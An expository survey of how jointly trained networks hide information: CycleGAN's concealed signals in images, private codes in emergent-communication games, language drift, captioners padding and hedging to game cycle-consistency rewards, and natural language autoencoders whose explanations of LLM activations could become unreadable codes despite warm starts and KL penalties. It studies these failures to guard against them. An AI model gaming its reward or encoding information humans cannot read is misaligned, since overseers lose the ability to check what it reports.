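The nuclei study tested noise, the denoiser and the cosine filter on the same task, so it is the most direct comparison of these repairs. Each figure in the table is an average over three synthetic datasets, and the ± shows their spread. The F1 score combines the share of marked nuclei that are real with the share of real nuclei that StarDist found. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of features that a network trained on ordinary photographs computes from generated and real images. A lower distance means more realistic images.

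| Repair | F1 at half overlap (%) | F1 at three-quarters overlap (%) | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 ± 4 | 43.3 ± 4 | 110.1 ± 3.0 |
| Noise | 50.3 ± 37 | 44.5 ± 36 | 104.9 ± 4.6 |
| Denoiser | 74.7 ± 2 | 62.4 ± 7 | 101.3 ± 3.5 |
| Cosine filter | 74.0 ± 1 | 67.4 ± 1 | 96.4 ± 0.7 |

The denoiser and the cosine filter did about equally well when the outlines only had to overlap by half, but the filter did better under the stricter standard and needs much less computation. Noise did worst, and its results varied so much that at least one of the three runs must have gone badly wrong. Utz and colleagues suspect that noise destabilises training. Bashkirova and colleagues didn't have this problem, so noise may need careful adjustment for each task.

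None of the repairs made the images less realistic by this measure, though Utz and colleagues doubt that statistics from ordinary photographs mean much for microscope images. They also noticed that noise made the texture of the nuclei slightly less realistic. On another collection, in which all the cells came from a single experiment, the translator hid less information to begin with, and the filter raised the F1 score at half overlap only from 92.1% to 94.1%.

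Even with the filter blocking the hidden signal, the generator still left out some of the nuclei in the input mask. But the reconstructed masks now showed the nuclei visible in the generated image instead of the ones in the original mask. Because these masks matched the images, Utz and colleagues used them as the outline labels for training StarDist.

The filter leaves the lower half of the frequencies untouched, so a generator could in principle move its signal there. The signal would be harder to conceal from the discriminator, because slower variations look like blotches or shading. Utz and colleagues saw no hidden signal with the filter, but with the denoiser, the reconstructed mask still contained some nuclei that were missing from the image. One likely reason is that the denoiser stays fixed while the generator trains through it. The generator can then learn patterns that the denoiser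 fails to remove, just as it learns patterns that the discriminator fails to detect.

### Sending the missing information separately

A designer can also give the missing information a place of its own. Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented CycleGAN*, worked with almost 50,000 photographs of shoes and with line drawings of the shoes' edges, but didn't tell the networks which drawing belonged to which photograph. An edge drawing doesn't record the colour of a shoe. In their system a third network, H, compares the photograph x with the drawing F(x) and produces a short list of numbers, the code c, for whatever the drawing leaves out. The reconstructor then receives both the drawing and the code:

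c = H(x, F(x))

E‖G(F(x), c) − x‖

The full system has a similar code for the opposite direction. Another discriminator keeps the distribution of codes close to a standard bell curve, so a user can later pick a random code and get a plausible shoe from any drawing.

Almahairi and colleagues compared Augmented CycleGAN with a version that received random numbers but had no network H to produce a code. When given a real drawing, that version produced shoes of different colours for different random numbers. But when given a drawing it had made from a photograph, it produced the same shoe whatever the random numbers were, because the drawing already contained the colour in a form people could not see. Augmented CycleGAN still produced varied shoes from its own drawings, and adding noise to the drawings damaged its reconstructions less, apparently because most of the colour information had moved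 into the code.

This didn't make the drawings less accurate. Their average squared error was 0.0079, compared with 0.0096 for a rival system trained with matched pairs for 10% of the data. The shoes were also closer to the real ones. Almahairi and colleagues searched for the code that best reproduced each test shoe from its real drawing. The remaining error averaged 0.070, compared with 0.079 for the version without H and 0.184 for ordinary CycleGAN, which can make only one shoe from each drawing.

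Unlike noise, a separate code weakens the incentive to hide information, because G can get the colour from the code and hiding it in a faint signal does less to lower the loss. F can still lower the loss by hiding details that don't fit in the code. But if the code is large enough to hold the whole photograph, G can ignore the drawing, and a good reconstruction is then no evidence that the drawing is right.

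### Asking for less than a full reconstruction

A street map doesn't have room for all the detail needed to reconstruct the roofs and trees in a photograph, so some designers have relaxed the requirement to reconstruct photographs. Bashkirova and colleagues suggest giving the reconstruction of photographs less weight than that of maps, and report substantially better images when they did so. Wu and colleagues mention methods that leave out the reconstruction of the richer image. These methods check only that a map can be recovered after being turned into a photograph, so the model has no reason to hide roofs in the map. It could still hide information when translating the simpler image into the richer one, which is the direction in which the nuclei went missing.

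Park, Efros and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation*, dropped the round trip entirely. Their system has no reconstructor. It takes a small patch of the output, such as the head of a generated zebra, and requires a network to identify the patch of the input that it came from. The candidates are the patch at the same position, here the head of the horse, and N other patches from the same photograph. An encoder turns every patch into a list of numbers, and the loss for one output patch v is

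−log [ exp(v·v⁺/τ) / ( exp(v·v⁺/τ) + Σ exp(v·vₙ⁻/τ) ) ]

The product v·v⁺ measures how similar the output patch is to the correct input patch, and the products v·vₙ⁻ measure how similar it is to the other input patches. The constant τ, which Park and colleagues set to 0.07, controls how strongly the loss responds to small differences in similarity. The loss is low when the output patch is much more similar to the correct patch than to the others.

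Identifying a patch takes far less information than reconstructing it. Picking one patch out of 256, for example, takes eight bits, whereas a reconstruction loss rewards every additional detail of colour and texture. The method therefore removes most of the incentive to hide information that doesn't belong in the output.

Image quality improved as well. On horses and zebras, the Fréchet inception distance fell from 77.2 with CycleGAN to 45.5. Park and colleagues also turned label maps of German streets into photographs and checked them with a segmentation network, which classified 69% of pixels correctly, compared with 56% for CycleGAN's. Training was 40% faster and used 31% less memory.

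As in the round trip, the generator and the encoder train together. Park and colleagues write that the two "conspire together" to make patches easy to trace. They mean this as a strength, and their pictures suggest that the encoder matches heads with heads and grass with grass. But a faint tag marking each patch's position would also lower the loss, and scores for realism and accuracy can't show whether the encoder uses one.

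Park and colleagues' method also doesn't stop a translator from inventing things. One of the failures they show is an animal with a tongue that wasn't in the source. Wu and colleagues later ran a larger test with brain scans, in which all the source scans were healthy but 60% of the target scans had tumours. After training, they translated 335 more healthy scans and ran a tumour detector on the results. Out of every 10,000 pixels, it flagged 21.9 in CycleGAN's translations, 17.0 in those of Park's method, and 24.7 in those of the method that uses rotated photographs instead of a reconstructor. All three methods have a discriminator, but only CycleGAN has a round trip. This supports Cohen and colleagues' view that matching the target collection produces the tumours.

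### Using the hidden signal to find what has no match

CycleGAN has to hide some content, such as place names, when it translates in one direction, and it invents largely the same content when it translates in the other. StegoGAN, which Wu and colleagues built, addresses both faults by making the hiding explicit and using it to learn which content is involved.

Training starts with a real map. Halfway through the network that turns maps into photographs, a small extra network gives each feature a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the feature has no match in photographs. Features with low scores form the photograph, while features with high scores bypass it and go straight to the network that reconstructs the map. Faint noise added to the photograph destroys any signal hidden in it, so the names on the map can reach the reconstruction network only through the bypass.

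The system then trains in the direction users care about, from photographs to maps. It generates two maps from each photograph. The first includes the unmatched features that the system extracted from the real map, such as place names, and the discriminator judges only this version. Because the extracted names already make the map look real, the generator doesn't need to invent any. The second map omits the extracted features, and a further loss keeps the two maps alike wherever their content has a match in the photograph. After training, users get the second version.

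Wu and colleagues tested this on 1,900 aerial photographs from the French national mapping agency. The training maps had place names, but the test maps didn't. With StegoGAN, 66% of pixels came within two brightness steps of the correct map, compared with 55% for the best competing method and 15% for CycleGAN. In the brain scans, the detector flagged 1.1 of every 10,000 pixels, a twentieth of CycleGAN's rate. In a third test, they removed every photograph with a motorway from the Google Maps collection and varied the share of training maps that showed one. StegoGAN drew no motorways at any setting, while the other methods drew more as the share rose. On the French maps and the brain scans, StegoGAN's images were about as realistic as those of the other methods, or more so.

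These tests measure only false alarms, where a network adds a feature that the source image lacks. None of the test images contained the feature, so a network that never draws a tumour would get a perfect score. StegoGAN was trained on source scans without tumours and learned to treat tumours as content with no match. The results don't show whether it would omit a real tumour from a patient's scan, which could be worse than inventing one.

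The open route also needs a limit, for the same reason as the code in Augmented CycleGAN, so StegoGAN uses a penalty to keep the number of unmatched features small. When Wu and colleagues removed the penalty, the network could send everything along the open route, and the Fréchet inception distance on Google Maps rose from 77 to 271. The penalty worked well at weights between 0.3 and 0.5, but at 0.6 the network invented motorways again. The right weight depends on which features count as unmatched. Wu and colleagues concede that this is subjective and recommend inspecting the regions the network marks as unmatched. On the French maps, the version with the best translations marked 81% of place-name pixels, but only about a quarter of the pixels it marked belonged to place names. It also marked some rivers and motorways as unmatched, possibly because they vary so much in appearance from the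 air.

All of these experiments used networks that train against a discriminator, which was the usual design for image translation when most of this work appeared. Diffusion models instead produce an image by removing noise from it in many small steps. In 2024, Wu and colleagues described their use for unpaired translation as a "nascent field". Some of these models include a cycle-consistency loss, which rewards hiding information however the network produces its images, but experiments on CycleGAN can't show whether diffusion models do hide it.

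## Messages and captions that only the receiving network understands

A network that writes symbols or words can't hide information in faint changes the way CycleGAN did, because any change to a word or symbol is visible. Its messages also hold far less information. The translation networks in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) had a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). One token carries at most log₂ 20,000 ≈ 14.3 bits, so a 12-token sentence holds at most about 21 bytes, compared with tens of kilobytes for the faint signal in a CycleGAN map.

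But as with the mirrored maps, the network can write "lion" for every elephant as long as the reconstructor learns to undo the swap. There are 64! ≈ 10⁸⁹ ways to pair 64 symbols with 64 objects, and they all get the same score. A person can therefore recognize every symbol in a message and still misunderstand it.

Training also works differently, because a network can't adjust a word by a tiny amount. The three older experiments below all use REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that samples messages and changes the network's parameters in the direction

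E[R · ∇ log π(m)]

where m is a message, π(m) is the probability that the network writes it, R is the reward it earned, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the parameters.

### A codebook for 64 objects

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, studied a game with 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles (such as dotted or solid). One network, A-bot, receives an object. The other, Q-bot, receives a task, such as reporting the object's colour and shape. Q-bot sends a symbol, A-bot sends one back, and they repeat this once, using symbols that at first have no meaning. The two networks each get a reward of 1 if Q-bot then reports both values correctly, and −10 otherwise.

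The researchers trained the networks on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. The networks scored 100% on the training objects in every version of the game. The table shows their scores on the new objects, where guessing would get both values right about 6% of the time.

| Q-bot's symbols | A-bot's symbols | A-bot's memory | Both values right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
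| 64 | 64 | Kept | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | Erased between rounds | 74.4% | 94.9% |

A-bot's two answers, each one of 64 symbols, could form 4,096 combinations. A-bot used these to identify the whole object, mostly regardless of what Q-bot had asked. For example, the pairs (14, 31) and (40, 1) both stood for a red filled triangle. The networks had in effect learned a codebook that had no entries for new objects.

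The second version gave Q-bot as many symbols as there were attributes and A-bot as many as there were values, twelve, but the bots didn't use a separate symbol for each attribute or value. Q-bot's first symbol stood for an unordered pair of attributes, and its second had no consistent use. A-bot's two answers together picked out one of the 16 possible pairs of values, so neither answer meant anything alone.

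In the last version, A-bot's answers could form only 16 combinations, too few to identify 64 objects. A-bot also had no memory, so it couldn't give a symbol one meaning in the first round and another in the second. Q-bot used one symbol for each attribute, and A-bot's answers had stable meanings. When Q-bot asked for the colour, 1 always meant blue, and when it asked for the shape, 1 meant triangle. A person would still need a key to read these messages.

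Kottur and colleagues cut the vocabulary and erased the memory in the same step, so the results don't separate the two effects. The test is also small, with about 13 unseen objects and six tasks each, or about 78 cases, although the jump from 38.5% to 74.4% is too large to be explained by the small sample. A-bot also received each object as a ready-made list of colour, shape and style, which makes it easier to find a code based on those attributes.

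### Symbols that work on pure noise

In *How agents see things* (2018), Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated a game devised by Lazaridou and colleagues. A sender network receives two photographs of different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet, one of which is the target. It sends one of 100 symbols to a receiver network, which has the same two photographs in random order and has to pick the target. Both networks get a reward if the receiver picks correctly.

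Lazaridou and colleagues also designed a harder version, in which the receiver gets different pictures of a beaver and a bayonet from the ones the sender gets. They intended this to make the symbols stand for kinds of things, because the networks no longer share the details of a particular picture.

In both versions of the game, a separate, pretrained network first turns each photograph into 4,096 numbers. Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced these with random numbers, so the inputs no longer depicted anything. Networks trained on identical photographs still picked the target in 95% of games, where chance is 50%. Those trained on different photographs picked it in 87% of games with random numbers, slightly more than the 83% they achieved in the game they were trained on.

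Bouchacourt and Baroni then looked at which photographs each network treated as similar. In the version with identical photographs, the sender's similarities correlated almost perfectly with the receiver's (0.98), but both correlated only weakly with the similarities in their input (0.33). For example, the sender treated two avocados as very different and a cabin in a field as nearly the same as a telephone.

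The symbols seem to describe how the target differs from the other picture. When Bouchacourt and Baroni switched which of two noise inputs was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. A symbol might mean, for example, "the one with the larger values in these features". One bit is enough to choose between two pictures, so the networks could succeed at the game without naming anything.

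Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the networks capture no conceptual properties at all, which the noise test can't establish. The test shows that the code works without objects, but the code may still depend on objects when the images contain them. When the networks saw different photographs of the same kind of object, they succeeded 83% of the time, so the messages must convey something that two beavers share and a bayonet lacks. That version was also hard to learn, with only 19 of 100 training runs succeeding, compared with 96 for identical photographs. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) adds that studies of this kind usually rely on fixed, pretrained image features, so they show how the symbols relate to those features, not how the networks would learn visual features themselves.

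### English that drifts between French and German

Lee and colleagues first trained two networks separately on talks, one to translate French into English and the other to translate English into German. They then trained the pair together on image captions, with the second network translating the first's English output. The first network's reward was the log probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence, and the second learned from the same German sentences. Neither network received the correct English during this joint training.

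Lee and colleagues had correct English captions for comparison, so they could measure how the intermediate language changed. They used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap in words and phrases with a human translation.

| Training | French to English | French to German through English |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training only | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second network trained further, first fixed | 27.18 | 22.37 |
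| Both trained on the German result | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with image constraint | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with language-model constraint | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with both constraints | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Joint training raised the German score by eight points and cut the English score by more than half. This is language drift, in which a network that starts with a human language moves away from it because the reward depends only on the result. Most of the German improvement also appeared when the first network stayed fixed, so letting the English change added only about two points to the German score and lowered the English score by nearly fifteen.

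In one example, an old man in a black jacket looks at a table. The English message was "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The German sentence correctly mentioned a man, although the message did not contain that word. The second network may have learned to read some other word as "man", or guessed a common subject.

Other changes were more systematic. In 15 of the 35 development captions where the English reference had "child", one model wrote "punk" instead, and the second network translated "punk" back into the German word for "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the networks must have developed this use during joint training.

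The first network repeats "table" because it isn't rewarded for ending its message, and repetition may help the second network. Lee and colleagues therefore had to cap each English message at the length of its French source.

To keep the English readable, they added a language model, which estimates how plausible a sentence is as English:

R = log p(German | English) + β log p(English)

The first term is the original reward, and β weights plausibility. Rewarding plausibility restored much of the grammar but little of the meaning. On a set of talks, the drifted model used the reference translation's nouns 38% of the time, and adding the language model raised this only to 39%. Lee and colleagues point out that a fluent sentence can still be a code. For example, "democracy is a political system" could in principle stand for two elephants and a lion.

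The image constraint addresses meaning by adding a reward when a pretrained retrieval model can match the English message to the photograph that the caption describes. With both constraints, the share of nouns rose to 43% and the researchers saw no more cases like "punk". Combining the image constraint with a language model trained on image captions instead of Wikipedia text brought the English score to 26.24, almost back to where it started. The image constraint contributed one to two points, about as much as the scores varied between runs, though a significance test on the middle run of each kind found a difference in every case.

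Both constraints also improved the German, so the unconstrained reward had led to drift and to a worse solution even by its own measure. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) lists similar failures in later experiments, including "two children dig holes in the planplanplan". The paper's own method replaced "the planplanplan" with "the earth", but in another example it produced "the dataare are ahead of the datad" for skiers in front of a lodge.

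### Captions that a model can turn back into a picture

Newer work applies the idea to image captions. A captioner (the generator) describes a photograph, an image model (the reconstructor) draws a picture from the description, and the score depends on how closely the picture resembles the photograph.

Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, used this to rank captions. Eleven existing captioners described about 7,600 photographs, and an image model called Stable Diffusion 3 drew a picture from each caption. DreamSim, a similarity measure modelled on human perception, compared the drawings with the originals. This gave 398,000 pairs of captions, each with a preferred one. The researchers then trained a reward model r to predict the preference directly from the photograph x and the captions, with the loss

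−log σ(r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ))

Here yᵢ is the preferred caption and yⱼ is the rejected one, and σ turns the difference between their scores into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred caption's score increases relative to the rejected caption's.

A private code cannot develop during the ranking, because the captioners never trained against Stable Diffusion 3. The ranking can only favour some existing captions over others.

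Bahng and colleagues also compared the preferences with human ones, using 1,000 pairs from each of two collections of detailed captions. The caption that produced the better drawing was also the one people preferred in 58.6% and 61.2% of pairs, where chance is 50%. A reward model trained on these rankings and similar ones for generated images did somewhat better, at 66.5% and 63.8%. Bahng and colleagues say that they were trying to measure how well text and image match, not to imitate human preferences.

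Some of the disagreement comes from the image model that does the reconstruction. In one reported failure, a short caption scored higher than a more descriptive one because the model drew the descriptive one badly. DreamSim also tends to rate images with similar foregrounds as more alike than images with similar backgrounds, so mistakes about the background may lower a caption's score only slightly.

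The check also tests a caption's completeness more directly than its correctness. *CCCaption* (2026) scores the two separately, with completeness as the share of facts in the image that the caption covers and correctness as the share of facts in the caption that the image supports. When a picture is drawn from the caption, an invented detail lowers the score only if it changes the drawing. When Bahng and colleagues used their reward model to choose the best of 250 captions, the captions it chose covered many details but were less accurate than those chosen by a method that uses another model to check whether the image shows what the text says.

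### Training a captioner on the drawings

Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues (2026), in *CycleCap*, put the captioner under direct pressure. For each of about 83,000 photographs, it writes eight captions, and the image model draws a picture from each. Training then makes a caption more or less likely according to its advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / s

where Rᵢ is the similarity between the drawing and the photograph, R̄ is the average for the eight captions, and s is their standard deviation. The image model stays frozen, meaning that training never changes it. A KL penalty, a cost for moving the captioner's word probabilities away from those of the original model, further discourages unusual wording.

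The table compares this with the original captioner, Qwen2-VL-7B, and with the same captioner trained on Bahng's ranked pairs. CAPability checks nine aspects of a caption, such as the number and colour of objects. In CapsBench, a language model answers questions about an image using only the caption. MMHal scores answers to questions about images on a scale from 0 to 6, with higher scores for answers that contain less made-up content.

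| Training | CAPability | CapsBench | MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.47 | 74.17 | 3.85 |
| Bahng's ranked pairs | 70.59 | 74.27 | 3.95 |
| CycleCap | 72.95 | 76.38 | 4.02 |

The gains are modest, but they appeared in all four captioners tested. They are some evidence against a private code, because a code that only Stable Diffusion 3 could read wouldn't help a different model answer questions.

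Whether training improved the captions depended on the similarity measure. On a smaller captioner, training with DreamSim raised the CapsBench score from 69.7 to 72.1. Training with LPIPS, which mainly compares structure, lowered it to 64.1 and lowered the MMHal score from 3.63 to 3.49. The image model was frozen in both cases, so freezing the reconstructor didn't prevent the captions from getting worse when the reward measured the wrong kind of similarity.

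### Padding, hedging and keywords

CycleCap's captions are also longer. The original captioner described a snorkeller on a coral reef in about 90 words. The trained one used about 260, mentioned the fish three times, and ended by "highlighting the connection between humans and the natural world", which an image model can't draw. Krestenitis and colleagues present this caption as more detailed and accurate, and some of the additions are real details. But their reward has no term for length, so it doesn't penalize sentences like the last one unless they make the generated image worse.

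Some of the text may not reach the image model. Bahng and colleagues limited captions to 77 tokens because they found that Stable Diffusion 3 couldn't process more. If the same limit applied in CycleCap's training, the reward for the snorkeller caption would have depended on roughly its first quarter.

*CoRe* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a network rewrites video search queries and gets its reward from a model that judges relevance. The relevance model received only the first part of a long query, so length beyond that limit didn't affect the reward. Within the limit, the network learned to add clauses mentioning several things the user might want, because the relevance model slightly favoured queries with more matching keywords.

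The clearest reports of padding in captioning come from a related reward, in which a language model has to answer questions about an image using only the caption. *CapRL* (2025) proposed this reward because captioners had learned to exploit other reward models by writing too much or too little. Its successor, *CapRL++* (2026), reports that captions still kept getting longer during training, because a longer caption answers more questions. Adding a length term to the reward controlled this growth.

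Hedging is another way for a captioner to raise its score without recognizing more of what is in the image. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains captioners with a judge that compares individual claims, and it reduces the reward for vague wording. Each hedge beyond an allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it to 61%. CycleCap has no such penalty, and one of its sample captions calls a man in a red suit "possibly a villain or a charismatic leader".

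Keyword lists are a more likely problem when the reward depends on retrieval. *Show, Tell and Discriminate* (2018) rewarded a caption when a model could use it to pick the original photograph out of a batch. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023) did the same with a frozen copy of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Retrieval requires only enough detail to rule out the other photographs. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) warns that CLIP-style models largely ignore grammar unless they are properly fine-tuned, so a list of well-chosen nouns could score as well as a sentence.

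One remedy is to use retrieval to find errors in captions as well as to reward success. *Re³Cap* (2026) retrieves one set of sentences for the photograph and another for the caption, then compares the content that recurs in each. Content that recurs only in the photograph's set suggests that the caption left something out, and content that recurs only in the caption's set suggests that the caption made something up.

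### Frozen and jointly trained reconstructors

A frozen image model keeps the vocabulary it learned from human captions, so it will draw a punk however often the captioner writes "punk" to mean "child". The captioner therefore has to use words more or less as people do, or at least as they did in the image model's training data.

This doesn't rule out odd wording that happens to suit one image model. Chu and colleagues forged their maps against a frozen network, and a captioner could in principle find phrases that work on Stable Diffusion 3 for reasons no reader would guess. A different image model can help check for this, since it is less likely to have the same quirks. Krestenitis and colleagues used one to draw from the finished captions, and report that the pictures resembled the originals more closely than those from rival methods. But they show this only through selected examples, and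 both image models probably learned from similar data. Neither their main experiments nor Bahng's test directly for private codes, for example by rewording a caption and measuring how much worse the drawing gets.

Other systems let the reconstructor learn too. *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* (2025) trains two versions. In one, the image generator is frozen. In the other, a single model writes the caption and draws from it, and the reward changes both abilities. That reward compares the original and redrawn images and never evaluates the caption, so it leaves room for the same kind of cooperation as in CycleGAN. *Leveraging Unpaired Data for Vision-Language Generative Models via Cycle Consistency* also trains captioning and image generation inside one model. According to Krestenitis and colleagues, it first needed about three million matched images and captions, which would at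 least start the training with ordinary word meanings. But Lee's networks also began with ordinary English, and joint training still changed it. Giving a jointly trained captioner's captions to an outside image model would be an especially useful test, because a private code should work much better with the partner that learned it.

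## Natural language autoencoders: keeping a reconstructable text readable

A natural language autoencoder uses two language models to describe the internal state of a third. One writes a description in English, and the other tries to reconstruct the state from that description alone. This is much like training a captioner together with an image model, except that nobody can check the description by looking at the input, because the input is a list of several thousand numbers.

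Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). They wanted to find out what a model represents internally but leaves out of its replies, such as a suspicion that a conversation is a safety test.

### From numbers to English and back

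A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model often used to test the method, each activation has 3,584 numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares activations to brain activity, which is also hard to decode.

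The method uses three copies of the same model. The first, the target, stays frozen. The researchers collect activations from one of its layers (in the Claude models, usually one about two-thirds of the way through).

The second copy, the activation verbalizer, is the generator. It receives a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector and a placeholder where the vector belongs. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before the first layer. The researchers replace the placeholder's list with the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs, one token at a time.

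The third copy, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the paragraphs inside another fixed prompt, then multiplies its own activation at the last token by a matrix and adds a vector to estimate the original activation. The reconstructor doesn't receive the text the target was reading, so it can only use the paragraphs to distinguish one activation from another.

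In one example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit".

### How the score works

Write h for an activation, z for the text that the verbalizer writes about it, and R(z) for the activation that the reconstructor produces from that text. The loss is

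L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

This is a reconstruction loss like CycleGAN's, but with squared differences. It averages over many activations and over the texts that the verbalizer might write for each. The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters.

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the loss of a system that always outputs the average. That system gets an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gets 1.

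Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing it gives a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for each. If the reconstructor produces (0.96, 0.28) for the first, the error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08. If it produces (0.6, 0.8) for the second, the error is 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40. The average loss is 0.24, so

FVE = 1 − 0.24 / 0.5 = 0.52

An FVE of 0.52 means that the text removes about half the error left by guessing the average. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this measure compares vectors, not claims. The score therefore doesn't mean that 52% of the text is true.

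### One training step

At each training step, the verbalizer writes several texts about each activation in a batch, and the reconstructor turns every text back into a vector. The squared error measures how far each vector is from the original activation. When Bazzani and Mossing (2026) later retrained the system on the open model Qwen3-8B for *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, they used 256 activations per step and eight texts for each.

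The reconstructor then learns by ordinary regression. Its inputs are the texts, and its correct answers are the original activations.

The verbalizer has to choose words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, as Lee's translation networks did. Its reward is the negative of the squared error. For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO, which compares the texts written about the same activation, much as CycleCap compares captions of the same photograph. If one text leads to an error of 0.3 and another to 0.5, training makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

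Both updates happen in the same step, and each treats the other network as fixed, but over many steps the two networks adapt to each other. Suppose the verbalizer writes "velvet" slightly more often when the target is reading a contract. The reconstructor learns through regression to associate "velvet" with contracts. Texts about contracts then get a higher reward if they contain the word, so the verbalizer writes it more often. Lee's translation networks could have come to use "punk" for "child" in the same way.

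### Rising scores and garbled text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation. The re-encoding argument implies that the verbalizer could swap every word for another without changing the loss, as long as the reconstructor swapped them back.

The verbalizer might also stop writing English altogether, because text that ignores grammar can fit more information into the same length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a common size for current models, each token can carry up to log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so 500 tokens can carry up to about a kilobyte. English uses only part of this capacity, because most sequences of tokens aren't sentences.

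The researchers first initialized the verbalizer and the reconstructor as copies of the target, but training was unstable. The verbalizer had never received a late-layer activation in place of a token, and it produced nonsense. In some runs, the text became garbled even though FVE increased.

The reconstructor receives only the text, so a rising FVE means the garbled text carried information about the activation. These runs are the clearest case of the score improving while the text became useless to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention them only briefly and don't report how many there were or how high their scores rose.

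### The warm start

Their remedy was a warm start, meaning supervised training on example texts before reinforcement learning. They cut passages of ordinary text at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 then read each passage and listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

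One passage, about the Korean Joseon dynasty, breaks off in the middle of the phrase "Annals of the Joseon". Claude's summary mentions the style of a formal historical chronicle, the arrests described earlier and the need to finish the dynasty's name. Claude saw the passage but not the activation, so the summary is a guess at the activation's contents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They used mainly ordinary text instead of conversations, hoping to give Claude less reason to speculate about an assistant's motives.

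The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of reinforcement learning steps added about the same amount. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

The warm start makes a private code less likely because the verbalizer begins reinforcement learning by writing texts close to Claude's summaries, so training mostly selects among variations on readable English. The reconstructor has also learned to read English, so it would gain little from garbled text at first. The effect lasts to some extent, as the summaries' short paragraphs with bold headings were still there at the end of training.

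But the warm start does not prevent later changes that raise the reward. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), a team in the MATS research programme added the same sentence, a declaration that Carthage must be destroyed, to every example summary in the warm start, and the verbalizer learned to repeat it. Reinforcement learning then removed the sentence from every text within the first 100 of its 780 steps. The texts were limited to 150 tokens, and the sentence used some of them without giving the reconstructor any information, because it was the same in every text.

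This is reassuring about useless additions, but the same process would keep an addition that helped the reconstructor, whether or not a person could understand it.

### The KL penalty

A second safeguard, the KL penalty, stays in place throughout reinforcement learning. As Šekrst and Geld explain, it compares the verbalizer's probabilities for the next token with those it had after the warm start. In its simplest form, training maximises

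E[ r − β log( V(z|h) / V₀(z|h) ) ]

where r is the reward, V(z|h) is the probability that the current verbalizer writes the text z about the activation h, and V₀(z|h) is the probability that the warm-started version would have written it. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and Bazzani and Mossing used 0.01.

Suppose the warm-started verbalizer would write "velvet" at a certain point once in 1,000 times, and training makes the word certain whenever the target is reading a contract. The word's probability has then risen by a factor of 1,000, whose natural logarithm is about 6.9, so the penalty for each use is about 6.9β. Training will still favor the word if it raises the reward by more than that. The penalty therefore discourages private codes but doesn't remove the incentive to use them.

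The penalty also depends on how strange the code looks. If the warm-started verbalizer is equally likely to write "big" or "large", always writing "big" for one kind of activation and "large" for another adds only β log 2 ≈ 0.69β to the penalty. Twenty such choices can distinguish about a million cases and add about as much as using "velvet" twice. The penalty is therefore effective against garbled text but much less effective against a code made of ordinary words in ordinary sentences.

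Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the texts' readability to both the warm start and the penalty. The drift in Lee's translation networks suggests that a good start may not be enough. The garbled runs show that the warm start helps, but they provide little evidence about how much the penalty contributes.

### An independent version

At about the same time, Slava Chalnev developed a closely related system called cycle-consistent activation oracles. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, it also combines a supervised warm start with reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

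Chalnev's warm start used about 50,000 exercises in answering questions about activations and guessing nearby words, while Anthropic's used summaries written by Claude. Chalnev's penalty also compares the verbalizer with the original language model rather than the warm-started one. This should discourage text to which the original model assigns low probability, but it does less to preserve what the verbalizer learned in the warm start.

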